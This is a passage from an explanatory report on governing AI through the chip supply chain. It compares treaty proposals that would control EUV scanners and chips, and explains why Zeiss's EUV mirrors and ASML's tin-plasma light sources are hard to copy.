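Existing chip alliances have a different purpose. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make its members' supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths less dependent on China, and the alliance does not address what its members may build. It has grown from seven signatories to sixteen members, according to Xataka's *EEUU incorpora a Países Bajos a la alianza Pax Silica* (2026). The Netherlands signed in June 2026, the same week its trade minister was lobbying Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands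 joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026).

### Why start with the scanner

An agreement to limit AI needs something that inspectors can count, and most proposals choose the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The draft comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about four times the proposed limit for its R1 model. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the limit, so reaching it quickly takes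 far more chips. Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants, and those plants need EUV scanners.

Inspectors have less to track at each step back along the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the industry makes millions of AI chips a year and that they are easy to move. ASML builds only dozens of EUV scanners a year, and they are far harder to move. ASML is also the only manufacturer of these scanners. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) reports that many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

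ASML also knows who bought each machine, and the buyers are a handful of large chipmakers. This may not reassure a suspicious government. In mid-2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML he was worried that an EUV machine had reached China, according to Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*. An agreement would therefore need a way to track machines after delivery.

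Buyers depend on ASML for parts and repairs after the sale. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their DUV machines. If EUV machines need at least as much maintenance, suppliers could withhold it to put pressure on a country that bought scanners and then broke the agreement.

Controlling scanners has limits as a way of controlling AI, and none of the detailed proposals relies on EUV alone. The same scanner can print phone processors and AI processors, so inspectors can't learn how the chips are used from knowing where the scanner is. Installed scanners would also keep running if sales of new ones stopped. AI methods keep improving too, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to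 train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s could train it in about a week. For this reason, their draft would also restrict some AI research and have inspectors monitor existing chips.

### What the proposals would control

Three proposals are detailed enough to compare.

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items under control | AI chips and the equipment for making them | Scanners, their optics and lasers, other tools, materials, chips | AI chips and the most advanced equipment for making them |
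| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | A treaty body, or the main chip-producing states together | Supplier states, relying on an international AI agency |
| Condition for access | Membership, inspection and a low risk that the buyer will divert the machine or quit | Declared transfers and matching inventories | Compliance with the agency's safeguards |
| Penalty | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the offender's AI project | Loss of future supplies, export controls, sanctions | No further imports until the state complies |

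Scher and colleagues propose the strictest controls on chipmaking equipment. Under their draft, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, though officials would track every sale. Every transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country, would need the consent of an executive council. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could block a decision. If ASML sold Intel a scanner for a plant in Arizona, China could stop the delivery. The Netherlands would have no vote unless the United States and China admitted it to the council, although the draft's commentary suggests that states with special leverage over AI might join later.

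Chips get this lighter treatment because they go out of date sooner than the fabs that make them, and a country could join, equip its fabs and then leave. The council could also cap the number of AI chips that members make each year, to stop anyone from building up spare capacity. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft would be looser on China than today's controls in one respect. Members could trade tools for making non-AI chips without asking the council, so a Chinese maker of car chips could buy immersion scanners that the Netherlands now restricts. But Chinese fabs also use immersion scanners to make AI chips. The draft leaves the full equipment list to an annex, where negotiators would have to decide how to treat machines that can make both kinds of chips.

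Al Ramiah and colleagues propose controlling individual parts through a three-tier register. The first tier includes EUV and High-NA scanners, Zeiss optics, Cymer lasers, chip-design software and measuring tools. The second includes masks, photoresists and special gases, and the third includes equipment for advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory. Like the MATCH Act's controls on components, this would make it harder to build a scanner from imported parts. The first-tier examples omit Trumpf's drive lasers, which an actual register would have to cover.

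Companies would declare each transfer and attach tags or codes to parts, and inspectors would check the declarations against what they found at suppliers and fabs. The register by itself would not limit how many chips anyone made, so Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest national production quotas. A chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose access to lithography tools.

Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" relies mainly on controlling chip exports. Supplier states would export large quantities of the best chips only to countries that regulate big training runs and pass an international agency's checks, a rule that copies part of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The supplier states would first build a registry of chip sales, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Audits and security features on the chips would come next. Supplier states would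 cut off countries outside the agreement only in the last phase.

A country that lost access to new chips could keep its old ones but would soon fall behind. Cutting off new scanners would be a weaker penalty because scanners age slowly, so suppliers would need to be more careful about selling one in the first place or be ready to stop servicing it.

### What governments could do now

Some of these measures need no new technology. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale, from ready to use now to speculative. Restricting equipment such as EUV scanners and monitoring fabs came out as ready now, and full control of chip production as achievable in the near term. (A summary table in the same paper is more cautious and puts the whole category in the near term.)

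*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a fuller list of what controlling fabs could involve. Inspectors could check that a fab made no more than an agreed number of chips, or only approved designs. If an agreement required a fab to close, other countries could confirm the closure with satellite images and electricity readings.

Meters built into AI chips to count their operations would give inspectors much more information, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. This delay is probably the best practical argument for starting with EUV, because suppliers can already refuse to sell scanners and could do so while engineers develop better ways to check what chips are doing.

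Ansari's rating is mostly about technology, though, and it rests partly on export bans already in force. Those bans show that allies can refuse to sell to a rival, but not that rivals would let each other's inspectors into their fabs or that the United States would give China a say over American orders.

Control over equipment works only while a few firms make it, as Ansari stresses, and China is trying to end its dependence on those firms. If China succeeded before the chip-level methods were ready, governments could no longer use the supply of scanners to make every chipmaker adopt those methods.

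### Who would set the rule, and for whom

Proposals differ most over how to treat China. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, has published a case for a small group of like-minded states to coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment against China. Belfield also expects an agreement to start without China, because of hostility between the US and China, Chinese anger at existing controls and Western fears of spying. But under Belfield's proposal, China could get access to chips if it accepted the safeguards and others could verify its compliance, an option that today's controls do not offer.

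Scher and colleagues would make China a founding member of the agreement. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up.

These positions follow from different goals. A group that wants to preserve the American lead has little reason to include China in an agreement, but a group that wants nobody to build superintelligence needs China, as a leading developer, to join and has to offer it something in return. Access to EUV machines would be a valuable offer, but only until China could make its own.

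Supplier states could reach an agreement sooner than the whole world could agree on a treaty, because there are so few of them. Belfield names five: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. For EUV the list would also need Germany, where Zeiss and Trumpf are based. But the United States is both a supplier and the home of most leading AI developers. A suppliers' group could deny machines to outsiders and still leave American companies unrestricted, unless Washington agreed to bind itself. Scher and colleagues' draft would bind it, but they concede that the political will does not exist and suggest beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures.

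Some Dutch campaigners want to restrict ASML's sales without waiting for Washington. In the newspaper De Volkskrant, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed selling the most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target is Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab. In December 2025, the campaign group PauseAI held a protest of around 25 people in Amsterdam, calling on ASML and the Dutch government to stop supplying companies developing superintelligence.

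Terafab is unusual because Musk also runs an AI developer. To reach most other AI developers, the Dutch government would have to tell chipmakers such as TSMC which customers they could serve, which is far more intrusive than refusing one buyer. Van Gerven (2026) shares the campaigners' concerns but argues in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* that only international agreements can meaningfully restrain AI. American power over the light source, which is made in San Diego, would also limit a purely Dutch or European rule, as Casteels (2026) explains in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*.

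Others would use EUV to gain a share of advanced AI rather than to limit it. In June 2026 the US government ordered the leading American developer Anthropic to cut off its most advanced models for users abroad, and the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. In *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, Boekestijn (2026) wants Europe to withhold ASML's machines from the United States unless Europeans get access to American models, and to talk to China if that fails. The research group Forethought describes a similar bargain, in which supplier states keep sending chips to the United States in return for frontier AI. Their threat to stop would be believable only if they were willing to sell chips and equipment to China instead, which Forethought admits is far outside mainstream politics.

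According to *Challenges to Chokepoints*, nobody has properly tested whether middle powers can turn chokepoints into this kind of influence. Even if they can, the bargain would work against a common rule on AI, because a government that threatens to sell scanners to whoever offers it better access cannot also promise to sell only to countries that accept limits.

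## Whether the Zeiss mirrors can be copied

Plans to use EUV as a lever assume that nobody outside the present supply chain can make the parts. Textbooks explain how Zeiss's mirrors work, and patents describe many of the designs. Anyone trying to copy the mirrors would have more trouble making the surfaces accurate to less than the width of an atom and building the instruments to measure that accuracy.

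### How the mirrors reflect EUV light

Neither lenses nor ordinary mirrors can focus EUV light. At a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, light passes from one material into another almost undisturbed, so a single surface reflects very little of the light that hits it nearly head-on. Even a boundary between molybdenum and silicon, one of the best combinations, reflects only about 0.15%.

A multilayer mirror adds up many of these weak reflections. Its coating has 40 to 50 pairs of layers, each with one layer of molybdenum and one of silicon. Light reflected one pair deeper travels farther by twice the pair's thickness. If that extra distance equals one wavelength, the returning waves rise and fall together, strengthening one another. Each pair must therefore be about half a wavelength thick, or 6.75 nanometres. In practice it is closer to 7, because the wavelength is slightly longer inside the layers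 and the light strikes them at an angle.

The reflected waves add by height, and a wave's energy depends on the square of its height. A boundary that reflects 0.15% of the energy therefore reflects a wave about 4% as high as the incoming one, so a few dozen boundaries can together reflect most of the light. The layers also absorb some of the light, which limits the reflectivity of real mirrors to about 70%. Peter Kürz, who took over Zeiss's EUV programme in 1999, reported 69.5% for an early coating. *Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2019), a talk by another Zeiss engineer, gives more than 67% for mirrors in production.

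In a standard scanner, the light reflects from four mirrors that shape the beam, then from the mask (itself a multilayer mirror), and then from six mirrors that project the image. After eleven reflections, little is left:

0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02, or 2%

Small differences in the coating therefore matter a great deal. If every surface reflected 65% instead of 70%, only 0.9% of the light would reach the wafer, and the scanner would need a light source more than twice as powerful to work at the same speed.

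### How accurate the surfaces must be

For a sharp image, light from every part of the mirror has to arrive in step. Opticians measure the departure from this ideal as wavefront error, which they average over the beam as a root mean square (rms). A common rule of thumb says that it must stay below one-fourteenth of a wavelength:

13.5 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.96 nanometres

A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path twice, once on the way in and once on the way out. A surface error *s* therefore causes a wavefront error of 2*s*. If the errors on the six projection mirrors are independent of one another, they partly cancel, and the total is 2*s* × √6. To keep that within the limit, each surface may be wrong by no more than

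*s* = 0.96 ÷ (2 × √6) ≈ 0.2 nanometres

A silicon atom is about 0.21 nanometres across. Any surface is uneven at the scale of its atoms, but its average height over a patch of many atoms can be accurate to a small fraction of an atom's width.

Chipmakers need better than this, because even slight distortions change a line's width or position. Migura gives an rms error of less than 0.05 nanometres for the mirrors in standard EUV scanners. Six such mirrors would produce a total wavefront error of about 0.24 nanometres, a quarter of what the rule of thumb allows.

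Zeiss says that if one of its mirrors were as big as Germany, the largest bump would be 0.1 millimetres high. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* makes the same comparison but gives 1 millimetre. Zeiss's number fits its specifications better. Enlarging a 45-centimetre mirror to 850 kilometres turns 0.05 nanometres into about 0.09 millimetres, although that is an average error rather than the largest bump. ASML's number would imply surface errors of 0.5 nanometres, which is too large for a sharp image.

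Each mirror's surface has to be accurate both in its overall shape and at smaller scales, because narrower bumps scatter light.

| Width of the bumps | What they do to the image | Instrument that measures them | Rms error in Migura's talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than about 1 mm | Distort it | Interferometer | Under 0.05 nm |
| About 1 micrometre to 1 mm | Spread stray light over it and reduce contrast | Interferometer with a microscope | Under 0.08 nm |
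| Less than about 1 micrometre | Throw light out of it altogether | Atomic force microscope | Under 0.10 nm |

The share of light that a rough surface scatters is roughly (4π × roughness ÷ wavelength)². At the EUV wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, a roughness of 0.2 nanometres scatters about 3.5% of the light at each mirror. At the DUV wavelength of 193 nanometres, the same roughness scatters about 200 times less. A firm can therefore make excellent DUV optics and still lack much of the skill needed to make EUV mirrors.

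### How Zeiss makes and aligns them

Each mirror starts as a block of glass or glass-ceramic that barely expands when heated. Every mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that hits it, and the heat would make ordinary glass change shape. *High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps: grinding, polishing, ion-beam figuring and coating.

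Robots do much of the polishing. Engineers then measure the surface and wear down the remaining high spots with a beam of ions (charged atoms), holding the beam longer where they need to remove more. They measure and correct the surface many times. A correction at one scale can do damage at another. For example, a small polishing tool can fix the overall shape but leave fine ripples.

According to Migura, Zeiss controls the thickness of the coating's layers to within 0.2%, or about 0.014 nanometres for each pair. A mirror with layers 1% too thick would reflect best at about 13.6 nanometres instead of 13.5 and would waste light from the other mirrors. An uneven coating also changes the mirror's shape. Kürz's early specification limited the error from the coating that engineers could not correct afterwards to 0.1 nanometres, half of the 0.2 nanometres calculated above.

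The mirrors also have to last. In *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, Kürz told World of Photonics that Zeiss developed coatings against oxidation and, with ASML, a way to clean the optics inside the machine.

Finally, Zeiss glues the mirrors into their mounts, fits them into a frame with sensors and motors, aligns them, and tests the assembled optics with EUV light. Zeiss says the complete optical system of a standard scanner weighs about 3.5 tons and has more than 35,000 parts. The motors have to keep the mirrors almost perfectly still while the wafer and mask move quickly back and forth nearby. For the newest optics, Gräupner and colleagues give a tilt limit of 0.1 nanoradians, which would span about 4 centimetres at the distance of the moon.

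### Why measurement is the hardest part to acquire

Engineers can correct only the errors they can measure. If their instrument is wrong by 0.1 nanometres, they will polish that error into the mirror, and the same instrument will then show a perfect surface. The makers of the Hubble Space Telescope had this problem on a larger scale. They assembled a test device incorrectly, so they polished the main mirror very precisely to the wrong shape.

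Zeiss measures each mirror's shape with interferometers. An interferometer reflects one beam of light from the mirror and another from a reference surface, then combines them into a pattern that shows differences in height. EUV mirrors have complicated curves that don't match a spherical reference. The instrument therefore needs extra optics to fit the test beam to each design, and those optics have their own errors.

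In an October 2000 talk, Kürz reported that repeated measurements agreed to within 0.061 nanometres, but estimated that they could still be wrong by 0.15 nanometres (Kürz 2000). Zeiss tried to find the errors that repetition would not reveal by measuring a calibration sphere and testing the whole system. A newcomer would have to do the same for its own instruments, because the corrections for Zeiss's interferometers would not apply to them. Twenty years later, Kürz still described measurement as "a huge challenge".

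A copier who stole or bought a finished Zeiss mirror would still need an instrument about as good as Zeiss's to measure its exact shape. The mirror could be useful for calibration if the copier also knew its intended shape.

Others have come close to this accuracy. SPIE's *Taking Optical Precision to the Extreme* describes another optics maker's polishing and measuring technology, accurate to better than 0.1 nanometres. American researchers have also tested EUV optics with EUV light to within 0.05 to 0.1 nanometres, and have published their methods. Zeiss therefore has no monopoly on the science of measuring mirrors, but nobody else has shown that they can work this accurately on one complex mirror after another, at the pace a scanner factory needs.

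### What High-NA adds

High-NA optics gather a wider cone of light, so they need larger and more steeply curved mirrors. Gräupner and colleagues give a surface limit of 0.03 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026) reports that individual mirrors weigh several hundred kilograms, about ten times as much as those in standard machines. In 2020, Kürz said the latest mirrors each took more than a year to make.

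To measure the mirrors, Zeiss built a 5-by-10-metre vacuum chamber that weighs more than 150 tons with its equipment. The vacuum removes air currents and sound vibrations that would distort the measurements. Kürz said in Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production* that no suitable measuring technology existed, so Zeiss and ASML developed it alongside the optics.

With the wider cones, the incoming and outgoing light would also have overlapped at the mask. Steeper angles would have separated them, but the mask pattern would then have cast shadows and blurred the image. Zeiss's optics instead shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, so a High-NA machine exposes only half a field at a time. A newcomer could leave all of this for later, because today's AI chips don't depend on High-NA.

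### What ASML's dependence on Zeiss reveals

Tom's Hardware reports that Zeiss can build the optics at only two sites, Oberkochen and Wetzlar. ASML's plan for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 requires roughly 390 projection mirrors, and its target for 2027 requires about 510. Zeiss is adding 25,000 square metres at Oberkochen to meet demand (ZEISS, 2026). It broke ground in May 2022, and in July 2026 staff moved into the first new building, which contains offices. Other buildings will follow in stages.

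ASML pays for much of this growth. At the end of 2025 it had €1.91 billion in loans outstanding to Carl Zeiss SMT and had paid another €1.19 billion in advance for optics, according to Tom's Hardware. ASML's 24.9% stake is slightly too small to block major decisions under German company law, so its influence comes more from its orders and financing.

Zeiss depends on ASML too. ASML bought €4.41 billion of goods from Carl Zeiss SMT in 2025, while SMT's total sales were €5.06 billion in the year to September. The periods differ by three months, but ASML probably accounts for more than 80% of SMT's sales. A rival scanner maker could not easily buy from Zeiss, since Zeiss has an exclusive arrangement with ASML and German export law would also apply.

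The annual report's warning about single suppliers gives some indirect evidence that Zeiss's mirrors are hard to copy. ASML says it follows a principle of "single sourcing, dual competence" for many parts, which presumably means keeping a second party able to step in, but it names no substitute for Zeiss's optics. ASML knows the designs better than any outsider and has good reason to want a backup, yet it lends Zeiss money to expand instead of paying for a second supplier.

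This suggests that duplicating Zeiss would be slow and expensive, but doesn't show that it would be impossible. ASML avoids second suppliers because of the cost, but a government that couldn't buy the optics at any price might accept that cost.

### What patents disclose and what they leave out

Kürz said in 2020 that more than 2,000 patents protected EUV technology. A patent applicant has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, so a newcomer can learn from these patents how to arrange the mirrors, what shapes to give them and which materials to use in the coating. Zeiss's conference talks also cover the order of the manufacturing steps and the accuracy required at each.

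Patents generally expire 20 years after filing, and ASML warns that their expiry could make key technology widely available. Even a valid patent may not stop a state-backed company that sells only at home if local courts won't enforce it.

A newcomer can also learn from public documents which approaches work. SEMATECH, a chip industry research consortium, surveyed experts on the obstacles to EUV in the late 1990s. Migura notes that optics went from a "potential showstopper" in 1997 to "solution anticipated" in 2001. State optics institutes in China, which already work on EUV mirrors, don't have to spend years finding out whether such mirrors are feasible, as Zeiss did.

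Patents usually leave out the practical details of production, such as how long to hold the ion beam over a particular bump, how a mirror bends when its glue dries, and how far to trust an interferometer on a given day. Some of this knowledge exists in files that a thief could copy, and ASML says outsiders and employees have stolen its intellectual property before. Much of the rest depends on equipment that a newcomer would have to build and people it would have to train. ASML says engineers with the right expertise are scarce and rarely found in other industries. Kürz put the network behind EUV at more than 1,200 suppliers, universities and research institutes, so even a well-informed defector from Zeiss would know only part of the process.

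### What would count as a match

Reports of a breakthrough in Chinese or other EUV optics could describe very different achievements.

| What a newcomer shows | What would still be unproven |
|---|---|
| One uncoated mirror accurate to 0.05 nm | The coating, the other mirrors and their alignment |
| A full set of coated mirrors, each reflecting at least 67% | Whether they form a sharp image together |
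| Lines of 13 nm half-pitch across a whole 26 by 33 mm field, in one exposure | Whether the image stays stable at full source power for months |
| The same results from dozens of sets a year | Little, as far as the optics are concerned |

The first result would be convincing only if someone measured it independently, because a faulty instrument can make a bad mirror look good. Printed wafers are better evidence, provided the newcomer made the mirrors itself and didn't take them from an ASML machine. To match Zeiss as a supplier, the newcomer would have to achieve the result in the last row.

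A newcomer could weaken the lever well before then. ASML's development scanner of around 2010 had a numerical aperture of 0.25 and printed lines at a half-pitch of 27 nanometres, finer than the 38 nanometres of a single DUV exposure. With a good enough light source, a Chinese fab could use optics of that standard to avoid some multi-patterning, even though they would not compete with Zeiss's.

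## Whether the light source can be copied

Other firms have come closer to copying ASML's light source than to copying Zeiss's mirrors. The Japanese company Gigaphoton has built its own EUV source and run it for long periods at more than 270 watts, according to *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2022). The sources in ASML's machines produced about 250 watts when chipmakers began using them for mass production. The basic method has been public for about 20 years. ASML and its suppliers spent much of that time getting the source to run steadily, and a newcomer would probably have to do the same.

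### How tin becomes light

At a few hundred thousand degrees, tin atoms lose around ten electrons each, and the resulting ions emit light strongly near 13.5 nanometres, the wavelength the mirrors reflect best.

The process starts with a droplet generator, which releases 50,000 drops of molten tin a second into a vacuum vessel. Each drop is about 30 micrometres across, less than half the width of a human hair. At that rate the generator uses more than 400 grams of tin a day, and almost none of it can be allowed to settle on a mirror.

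A weak laser pulse, the pre-pulse, then flattens each drop into a disc. A thin disc absorbs less of the light it produces (van de Kerkhof, Yakunin et al., 2021, *EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma*) and gives the next pulse a larger target. That main pulse comes from a carbon-dioxide laser of more than 20 kilowatts and turns the disc into plasma, a gas of ions and electrons.

The plasma shines in all directions. A bowl-shaped mirror called the collector catches the light going in about 40% of those directions and focuses it through a small opening, the intermediate focus, into the scanner. The laser beam enters through a hole in the middle of the collector.

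Low-pressure hydrogen protects the mirrors. In the source, it slows the tin ions flying towards the collector, and reactive hydrogen atoms turn settled tin into a gas that pumps can remove. The rest of the scanner also contains hydrogen, at about one twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, to keep its mirrors clean.

Trumpf says its laser amplifier supplies both pulses, raising them from a few watts to 40 kilowatts. ASML's San Diego division develops the rest of the source, including the droplet generator, the vessel and the controls that make each pulse hit its droplet.

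Very little of the laser's energy ends up as usable light. Engineers call the share that becomes EUV light of the right wavelength the conversion efficiency. ASML's San Diego engineers put it at about 5% (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017, *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*). A 20-kilowatt laser therefore produces about 1,000 watts of EUV, but some of that misses the collector and the collector and the hydrogen absorb more. Only about 200 watts reach the scanner. The whole process takes roughly a megawatt of electricity, by the estimate of Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*

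### How power sets a scanner's output

Photoresist needs a certain amount of light energy per square centimetre, called the dose. The time needed to expose a wafer follows from it:

exposure time = dose × exposed area ÷ (source power × share of light reaching the wafer)

Most of the values come from a paper by Fomenkov and colleagues. In one example, they use a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre. A 30-centimetre wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres. They also say that a 200-watt source should put about 0.55 watts on the wafer, or 0.275% of its power. Eleven reflections at 70% each would leave 2%, so the scanner presumably loses light in other ways too. ASML doesn't disclose the real share, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

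For a 250-watt source, this gives

0.020 × 707 ÷ (250 × 0.00275) ≈ 21 seconds

The scanner also needs time to step between fields and swap wafers. Fomenkov and colleagues assume that the source fires 60% of the time in a scanner processing 100 wafers an hour, or one every 36 seconds. That leaves about 14 seconds per wafer for everything else.

| Source power | Exposure time | With handling | Wafers per hour | Wafers per hour at twice the dose |
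|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 W | 343 s | 357 s | 10 | 5 |
| 250 W | 21 s | 35 s | 103 | 65 |
| 1,000 W | 5 s | 20 s | 184 | 146 |

The formula fits ASML's early figures well. At 11 watts it gives 7 wafers an hour, and ASML (2012) reported up to 7. At 30 watts it gives 19, and ASML expected 18. At 105 watts it gives 57, below ASML's target of 69, so ASML may have assumed a lower dose or faster handling.

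The least certain value is the share of the source's light that reaches the wafer. Van de Kerkhof and colleagues say that each field gets roughly a tenth of a second of light from a 250-watt source, which would imply a share of about 0.7% at the same dose. Even at that share, a 15-watt source would expose only 24 wafers an hour.

At low power, exposure takes up nearly all the time spent on each wafer, so doubling the power nearly doubles the output. At 1,000 watts, handling takes longer than exposure, so ASML has also had to speed up the rest of the machine. Its current scanner processes 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds, barely more than the handling time alone in the 2017 example.

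An EUV scanner is worth using only if it can compete with multi-patterning on DUV machines. If a layer needs four exposures, a DUV scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour can finish that layer on 50 wafers an hour. By the formula, an EUV scanner needs about 90 watts to match that. It needs more power to justify its higher price, although it also saves masks and etching steps.

A Chinese start-up demonstrated a 15-watt source in October 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). About 22 scanners with such sources would match the output of one ASML scanner, but they would need 132 projection mirrors instead of six, making the shortage of mirrors much worse. A government that didn't care about cost might still find a use for one 15-watt machine. Running without a break, it could finish about 4,400 wafers a year of a design with 20 EUV layers.

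### Why 250 watts took until 2018

| Year | Source power | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 W | First machines at chipmakers |
| 2012 | 30 W | Laboratory, under production conditions |
| 2013 | 50 W | Development systems |
| From 2014 | 40 W, rising to 100 W | Next generation of machines |
| 2017 | 210 W to 250 W | ASML's own reports of stable power |
| 2018 | 250 W | Sources for mass production |
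| 2024 | Over 500 W | ASML's NXE:3800E scanner |
| 2025 | 1,000 W | Research facility in San Diego |

Cymer, then an independent company, made the sources for the early machines. It used a simple design in which the tin drop triggered the laser. As a drop crossed the focus of the beam, it reflected light back into the laser, which released the stored energy. This timed the pulse automatically, but engineers couldn't control the pulse's shape, and stray reflections limited the energy the laser could store. About 8 kilowatts of laser power hit the tin, and only 0.8% of that became EUV light.

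Cymer's engineers then switched to a small laser, fired in time with each drop, and a chain of amplifiers. That raised the output to 30 watts, though the conversion efficiency was still only about 1%. Adding the pre-pulse raised the efficiency to 2.5%, and later improvements to the laser and its pulses raised it to about 5%.

Between the 10-watt and 200-watt designs, laser power rose about two and a half times, while conversion efficiency rose about six times. A newcomer with a 20-kilowatt laser but only Cymer's 2011 conversion efficiency would therefore get about 25 watts rather than 200.

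The output also has to be steady. Each field receives roughly 5,000 pulses, and for the finest features the total dose can vary by only a few percent. Cymer's early sources kept about 45% of their power in reserve to make up for weak or missed pulses, and by 2013 this had fallen to about 30%.

Much of the delay came from making the high power reached in tests reliable in a fab. According to *Laser pre-pulse proves key to EUV ramp* (Hatcher, 2012), Cymer reported a peak of 160 watts in February 2012, but with the source firing only a small part of the time. That October, ASML (2012) told investors that its supplier had demonstrated 50 watts, but that only 30 watts had proved reliable under production conditions. The machines at chipmakers were running at no more than 11 watts.

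Peter Wennink, then ASML's finance chief, said in May 2012 that "wattage is not the issue". He said the tool had to work 75% of the time and that ASML was concentrating on reliability. He was too optimistic about power in expecting machines to expose 125 wafers an hour by mid-2015, which ASML thought would take 250 watts. But he was right that uptime was a serious problem. Early sources were available 70% of the time (Fomenkov, Brown and colleagues, 2012, *Light sources for EUV lithography at the 22-nm node and beyond*). By 2021 ASML had reached 92% availability at 250 watts, with more than 85 scanners installed (Brandt, Graham and Fomenkov, 2021, *Performance and availability of EUV Sources in high volume manufacturing*).

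Several faults caused the lost time. A speck of dirt in the droplet generator's nozzle could send drops off course. Gigaphoton had so much trouble with this in 2012 that it reported progress when its laser was hitting more than half of the drops. The lenses that focused Cymer's laser beam also performed poorly in the heat at higher power, so engineers replaced them with mirrors.

Tin debris was harder to deal with, because it spoils the collector slowly. Gigaphoton measured the loss of reflectivity at less than 0.15% per billion pulses, which take under six hours to fire. A collector losing 0.15% each time would lose a tenth of its reflectivity after 16 days of continuous firing and more than three-quarters after a trillion pulses, or about 230 days. ASML was working towards a collector life of a trillion pulses, according to Fomenkov, in *Laser produced plasma EUV sources for HVM 7nm node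 lithography*.

Chipmakers helped solve these problems. Hacker describes how engineers from ASML and TSMC redesigned the droplet generator and the way the laser hit the tin. The new drops were about half the size but gave as much EUV light, so they left less debris. The two companies were aiming for 500 wafers a day for a month. By the formula above, even an 80-watt source could expose twice that many a day if it never stopped.

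### Why ASML bought Cymer

ASML announced its purchase of Cymer, the light-source maker, in October 2012 and completed it on 30 May 2013 (ASML 2013). By then ASML's newest scanner could print 16-nanometre lines in a single exposure, but the company said the light source was what limited the productivity of its EUV machines. Further work on the optics or stages would therefore have done little to make them faster.

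ASML had no good alternative to Cymer. Wennink called Cymer's source "literally, the only viable source" for ASML's first production machines. Gigaphoton had only a 7-watt source in use and was late with a 50-watt one. Another supplier, Ushio, had reached 30 watts by making plasma with an electrical discharge, but its source didn't fit ASML's new scanner.

Owning Cymer also made it easier to develop the source and the scanner together. The source has to fire in step with the moving wafer, and tin that escapes from it can dirty the scanner's mirrors. When two companies share such a problem, they can lose time working out whose part is at fault. ASML said the merger would make development more efficient, make the modules simpler to integrate and reduce risk.

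The purchase did not end the delays. ASML had promised 105 watts for chip production in 2014, but its new machines produced just over 40 watts in the middle of that year. Nobody can know how long the work would have taken without the purchase. Even with the leading team, plenty of money and customers eager to test its machines, ASML needed about five years to get from 50 watts in a demonstration to 250 watts. A newcomer could avoid some of ASML's mistakes but would probably start without such a team or customers.

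### The 1,000-watt source

ASML has continued to raise the power of its light source. The source in its NXE:3800E scanner produces more than 500 watts, which required a better droplet generator, laser, collector and control system (Hummler, 2024, *High-power EUV light sources (>500w)*).

In February 2026 ASML announced that its light source had reached 1,000 watts in San Diego. Its engineers doubled the number of drops to 100,000 a second and added another shaping pulse. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, one pulse flattens the drop, another thins it out, and the carbon-dioxide laser then turns it into plasma. By heise online's figures, the old design makes 600 watts from 50,000 drops a second, or 12 millijoules per drop, and the new one makes 10 millijoules per drop. The whole increase therefore comes from hitting more drops, which leaves half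 as much time between drops to clear the debris.

Michael Purvis, who leads ASML's work on the source, told Reuters that the 1,000 W demonstration was not a "parlor trick" and that the system met the same requirements as a customer's machine. But ASML calls it a research milestone and expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030. Scanners would then expose 330 wafers an hour, though the rest of the machine would have to withstand the extra power and move its masks faster. Source power should no longer limit output, according to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026).

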